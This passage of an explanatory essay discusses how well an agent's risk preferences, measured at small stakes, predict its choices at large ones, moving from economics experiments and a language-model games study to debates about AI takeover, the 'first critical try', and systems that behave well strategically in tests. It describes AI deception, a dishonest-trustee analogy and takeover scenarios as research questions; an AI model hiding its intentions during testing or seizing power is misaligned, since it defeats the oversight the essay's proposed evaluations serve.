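Suppose the agent can finish a task worth 50,000 on the same scale by destroying a database of a million files. Under the first formula it would refuse, and under the second it would go ahead. To distinguish the formulas using only the tests, the company would have to measure the utility of losing 100 files to within half a percent. Even perfect measurements wouldn't be enough to predict the decision, because a third function could equal −n up to 100 files and take any values beyond that.

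### Offering a small chance of the large outcome

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method avoids guessing the shape, because it brings the extreme outcome into the test at a low probability. Set the utility of the present situation at 0 and the utility of some modest gain at 1. Then offer the agent a choice between the gain for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a much bigger outcome, X, with nothing otherwise. If the agent is indifferent,

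1 = 0.001 × u(X) + 0.999 × 0, so u(X) = 1,000.

The method also works for disasters. If an agent is barely willing to accept a gain with a utility of 1 when it comes with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and the two utilities add up, the disaster has a utility of −1,000.

Economists reason similarly about dangerous jobs. If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance of dying, economists value a "statistical life" at $10 million. Few of those workers would accept $10 million for certain death. The figure reflects how they trade money against small risks, and the ten-millionth dollar is worth less to them than the first. Similarly, a thousand of the modest gains wouldn't necessarily make up for a disaster with a utility of −1,000.

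The calculation works only if the agent maximises expected utility, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of X counts for a thousandth of X. Cox and colleagues' imaginary agent, which raises probabilities to the power 0.9, would treat that chance as about one in 500. If it were indifferent in the first example, X would be worth about 500 to it, half the observer's estimate. An agent that rounds such small chances down to zero would accept the risk of disaster for any gain. The observer would conclude that it didn't mind the disaster, although it might go to great lengths to avoid a one-in-ten chance of it.

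Any error in measuring the point of indifference is also multiplied by 1,000. If the observer can locate that point only to within 0.2, the utility of X could be anywhere from 800 to 1,200. If the agent thinks the chance is one in 5,000 rather than one in 1,000, the true utility of X is 5,000.

As with the random incentive method, the lottery must have a real chance of producing the outcome it offers. An observer who carries out 1,000 lotteries, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of X, has a 63% chance of producing X at least once, which is far too high if X is a catastrophe.

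An observer can sometimes learn from risks that the agent already takes. A coding agent that skips a two-minute backup before a risky command accepts some chance of a large loss to save two minutes. The observer doesn't have to set up this lottery, but does have to find out how likely the agent thought the loss was.

### Scaling up the stakes

Experiments with people show that extrapolation can go badly wrong over even a modest range. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of each lottery's higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payment would take the safer lottery four times and then switch. They picked one of the ten choices at random and paid out its result.

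They then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes hypothetically and sometimes in cash. The table shows the average number of times people took the safer lottery.

| Size of prizes | Hypothetical | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as the real stakes rose, but their choices hardly changed as hypothetical stakes rose. Only 19 people faced prizes 50 times the original size and 18 faced prizes 90 times the original, so the averages for those groups are rough. But of the 93 people who made both real and hypothetical choices at 20 times the original stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money and only seven were less cautious.

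Everyone who faced the large real prizes in these sessions had already made choices with small ones, and other economists objected that this order might explain part of the effect. In a 2005 sequel to *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury gave each person only one list of choices. Multiplying real prizes by 20 still raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying hypothetical prizes by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7.

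Taken alone, the small-stakes results from 2002 fit either of two common utility functions. With either u(x) = x^0.7 or u(x) = −e^(−0.2x), a person takes the safer lottery five times, close to the actual average of 5.2. When the prizes are 20 times as large, the first function still predicts five safe choices and the second predicts nine. The first prediction doesn't change because multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies every utility by the same factor. The actual average was 6.0, so both predictions were wrong.

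Holt and Laury found that a formula combining the two functions matched the choices fairly well at all four levels. They could estimate it only because they had paid for the high-stakes choices, and it isn't reliable at stakes above those. With their fitted values, $1,000 for certain has a higher utility than a 98% chance of $1 million, but very few people would prefer the $1,000.

Formulas fitted to language models can break down in the same way. Buchanan and Foster's formula described Ministral 3 8B's choices between investments with expected returns of 2% to 18%. If we extend it far beyond that range, it predicts that the model would prefer a guaranteed return of 44% to a guaranteed return of 80%. This prediction is not credible, but nothing in the fit shows where the formula stops being useful.

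### Small refusals and absurd predictions

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that the problem extends beyond particular formulas. His proof concerns someone who, at any level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. It assumes that they maximise expected utility and that their utility function is concave, meaning that an extra dollar is never worth more to them than the one before.

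If a person turns down the bet, the next $11 would add no more utility than the last $10 did. A dollar at the top of this $21 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to them as a dollar at the bottom. Since they would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least 1/11 with every further $21. Once they are $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Because the value falls this fast, even an unlimited gain would add only a finite amount of utility, and a moderate loss can outweigh it.

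Rabin showed that if someone maximizes a concave utility function over total wealth and always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, they would also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount. Likewise, if they always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, they would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Most people would take some of these larger bets, so this kind of utility function can't explain both their refusals of small bets and their choices about larger ones.

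One common explanation is that people judge a small bet as a gain or loss relative to their current position, as Samuelson's colleague may have done, instead of adding it to everything they own. Holt and Laury concluded more narrowly that aversion to a risk of a fixed size must weaken as payoffs grow. Either way, an observer who sees an agent refuse a small risk shouldn't assume that the same utility curve applies to large ones.

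### Whether caution carries over

Extrapolation might still work if an observer only needs to know whether an agent will be more cautious than others, rather than exactly how cautious it will be.

The evidence from insurance is mixed. *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) compared the deductibles that the same households chose for car and home insurance. It rejected the hypothesis that each household had one stable attitude to risk, and many households appeared more risk averse about their homes. The test assumes that households know how likely they are to make a claim, so a family that overestimates the danger of fire would look more risk averse about its home than it is.

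Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices across three kinds of property insurance and two kinds of liability insurance, to see whether households that were relatively cautious about one kind were also relatively cautious about the others. The ranking of households by caution was stable when the stakes were of similar size, but not when they were very different. Wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, by Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result, that people's choices across five kinds of insurance from their employer had a substantial component in common.

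Finding that one model is more careful than another with scratch files may therefore help a developer predict which will be more careful with other small losses. But the 2018 result is a reason not to assume that the same model will be more careful when the loss is a thousand times larger.

### From choice tests to games

Language models' preferences can fail to carry over from one kind of task to another even when the stakes stay the same. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared standard choice tests with strategic games. Three open-weight models took 15 tests, such as dividing money with another person or paying to reduce environmental damage. They also played three games in which their own earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment could conflict. The partner followed a fixed rule,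 which the models were given in the prompt.

The researchers described the models' preferences in both settings with one utility function, which had weights for money, inequality and the environment. A parameter, θ, divided the weight on money between the model and its partner. At θ = 0 the model cares only about its own money, and at 0.5 it cares equally about its own and its partner's. The researchers also allowed for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat earlier moves, so that these wouldn't automatically look like selfishness.

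In one game, players decide how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to each of the two players. Contributing one costs the player 0.4 tokens and gives the partner 0.6. If money is all that matters, the change in utility is proportional to

(1 − θ) × (−0.4) + θ × 0.6 = θ − 0.4.

A model with a θ of 0.5 should contribute, and one with a θ near 0 should keep its tokens. When Abels and colleagues gave no instructions about what to value, the estimated θ for all three models was about 0.5 in the choice tests but close to 0 in every game. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the tests.

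Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. The games' wording might have contributed, since the researchers used only one description of each. It's unclear which estimate is closer to what the models "really" prefer, or whether they have one preference that applies in both settings.

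Preferences carried over better from one game to another. The researchers gave the models 23 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and estimated preferences separately in each game. Estimates from one game generally matched those from another about as well as the assigned priorities did, and sometimes better. For money and the environment, they also matched better than estimates from the choice tests did. The game that shared important features with both of the others predicted them best.

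Even between games, there were large exceptions. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another. All the games were short, and the study didn't compare small stakes with large ones. An observer who uses a questionnaire to predict an important real decision faces a similar change in setting, as well as a change in stakes.

### The first critical try

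AI safety researchers have argued for years about the most extreme case, in which an AI system could disempower or kill everyone if it tried. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that developers must get such a system right on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. He restated the argument in 2026. Any experiment that people can survive must involve a system that can't yet kill them, and a system that reasons well will know this. The decisive case therefore always differs from the tests in a way that matters to the system's choice.

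One of Yudkowsky's analogies is that we can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. Suppose a dishonest trustee values a good reputation at $1 million. This trustee would return $10, $1,000 and $100,000, just as an honest one would, so no number of small loans would distinguish the two. Returning small sums preserves the chance of a larger theft, but this option value disappears once the sum is large enough. The dishonest trustee would therefore keep the billion without any change in preferences.

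Another example is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely cause was an explosion after fuel vapour built up in the feed lines during the 11-month flight. NASA's engineers had experience from earlier missions, understood the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but they hadn't exactly reproduced the conditions of those 11 months. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe, and face a much larger change in conditions.

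In reply to the 2022 version, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that the first critical try must succeed with the claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach developers anything about alignment. Christiano accepts that some failures would be irreversible but expects developers to learn a lot by trial and error before one occurs. The researcher Sam Marks added that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the problem and try again.

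Yudkowsky's 2026 version explicitly allows for learning from weaker systems. NASA also learned from its earlier probes, and without that knowledge the Mars Observer would probably have failed sooner. So both sides accept that people can learn from small attempts and that some large ones cannot be repeated. They disagree about how much of what developers learn in safe conditions will still hold in the decisive case.

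### When there is a decisive case

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analysed when a first critical try would occur. In a trivial sense, the first sip from any bottle of water is one, because the bottle might contain poison, but this is too unlikely to worry about. The idea becomes important when AI systems have the power to take over, because people's safety then depends on what the systems choose.

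Carlsmith distinguishes four situations of this kind. A single system might be able to take over alone, or several might be able to do it by coordinating. Many systems might also each seek power without coordinating, over a short or a long period, and together leave humans with no control. Carlsmith thinks people might prevent the first by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. That would probably require other AI systems, which makes the second harder to avoid. Preventing systems from communicating could stop them from coordinating, but not from making many separate attempts in a short time. If the attempts were spread over a longer period, people would have more time to notice and correct them.

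Whether a single system could take over alone affects whose preferences an observer needs to predict. If none could, misjudging one system's utility function may be survivable. But if most of the systems are copies of the same model, the observer must still predict that model's preferences in a situation it has never faced.

### Generalising from safe cases to dangerous ones

In an essay on controlling AI systems' motivations, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system on *safe inputs*, which give it no opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but they must then rely on it to behave well on *dangerous inputs*, which give it that opportunity.

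Carlsmith uses a silly example to show that a first try isn't always hard to get right. Suppose an AI system has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout its training, it could press a button to get more computing power, which would help with most tasks, but the developers have trained it not to press the button. To predict what it will do when it first meets a Dolphins fan, they can keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of its training too. If the system leaves the button alone the first time it meets each of these groups, it will probably do the same with Dolphins fans.

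This reasoning requires that the system isn't hiding its intentions and that meeting Dolphins fans is much like meeting the other groups. The second condition can be made explicit with a rough calculation. Suppose a system behaves well in all of 30 held-out situations. If the real decision is simply one more situation of the same kind, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it goes well at 31/32, or about 97%. Let t be the probability that the real decision is of the same kind, and suppose that otherwise the chance is only 50%. The overall chance is then

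t × 0.97 + (1 − t) × 0.5.

If t is 0.9, the chance is 92%, and if t is 0.3, it is 64%. With unlimited successful tests these figures would rise only to 95% and 65%. Christiano and Yudkowsky would choose different values of t, so they could reach very different conclusions from the same test results, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't bring them much closer to agreement.

To raise t, Carlsmith suggests that developers increase a system's capabilities while it has only safe options, test the improved system thoroughly, and only then give it more power. That way, they avoid making the system more capable at the same time as they first give it dangerous options. It's easier to predict whether a kind, honest person would steal your money if given the chance than to predict what they would do after taking a drug that greatly increased their intelligence. But this approach gets harder as systems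 improve, because a very capable system may find a dangerous option in a situation that would have been safe for a weaker one.

### Evidence that would help

Researchers could learn about t by testing predictions across changes that are large but still safe. They might fit an agent's preferences using disposable files, predict what it will do with valuable data that have secure backups, and then check the prediction. If the predictions held up through several increases in stakes and new kinds of option, Christiano's optimism about learning from earlier trials would look more reasonable. If they failed whenever the agent gained a new kind of power, Yudkowsky's position would look stronger, even if the agent behaved well in between. Holt and Laury's results are a warning here, because people became more cautious each time the stakes rose.

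Researchers could apply the same test to successive models. If they can predict a new model's choices from what they know about a weaker one, they have some reason to trust the next extrapolation. Writing down the predictions in advance matters because it's easy to find a utility function that fits the choices afterwards.

Marks's suggestion also implies that dangerous tendencies usually appear first in systems too weak to hide them, which can be tested. Mythos 5's attack in July 2026 fits this pattern because people noticed it before it did any known harm.

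Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if a system might be behaving well strategically, because we would see the same results if Yudkowsky's argument were correct. Misbehaviour is more informative, as is evidence from a system's internals about why it behaved well. The most direct evidence would come from convincing a system that it had a real chance to take over when it didn't, and seeing what it chose. Carlsmith thinks this could solve much of the problem, and that developers might do it by altering the system's beliefs directly, but he doubts they can count on fooling a system more intelligent than they are.
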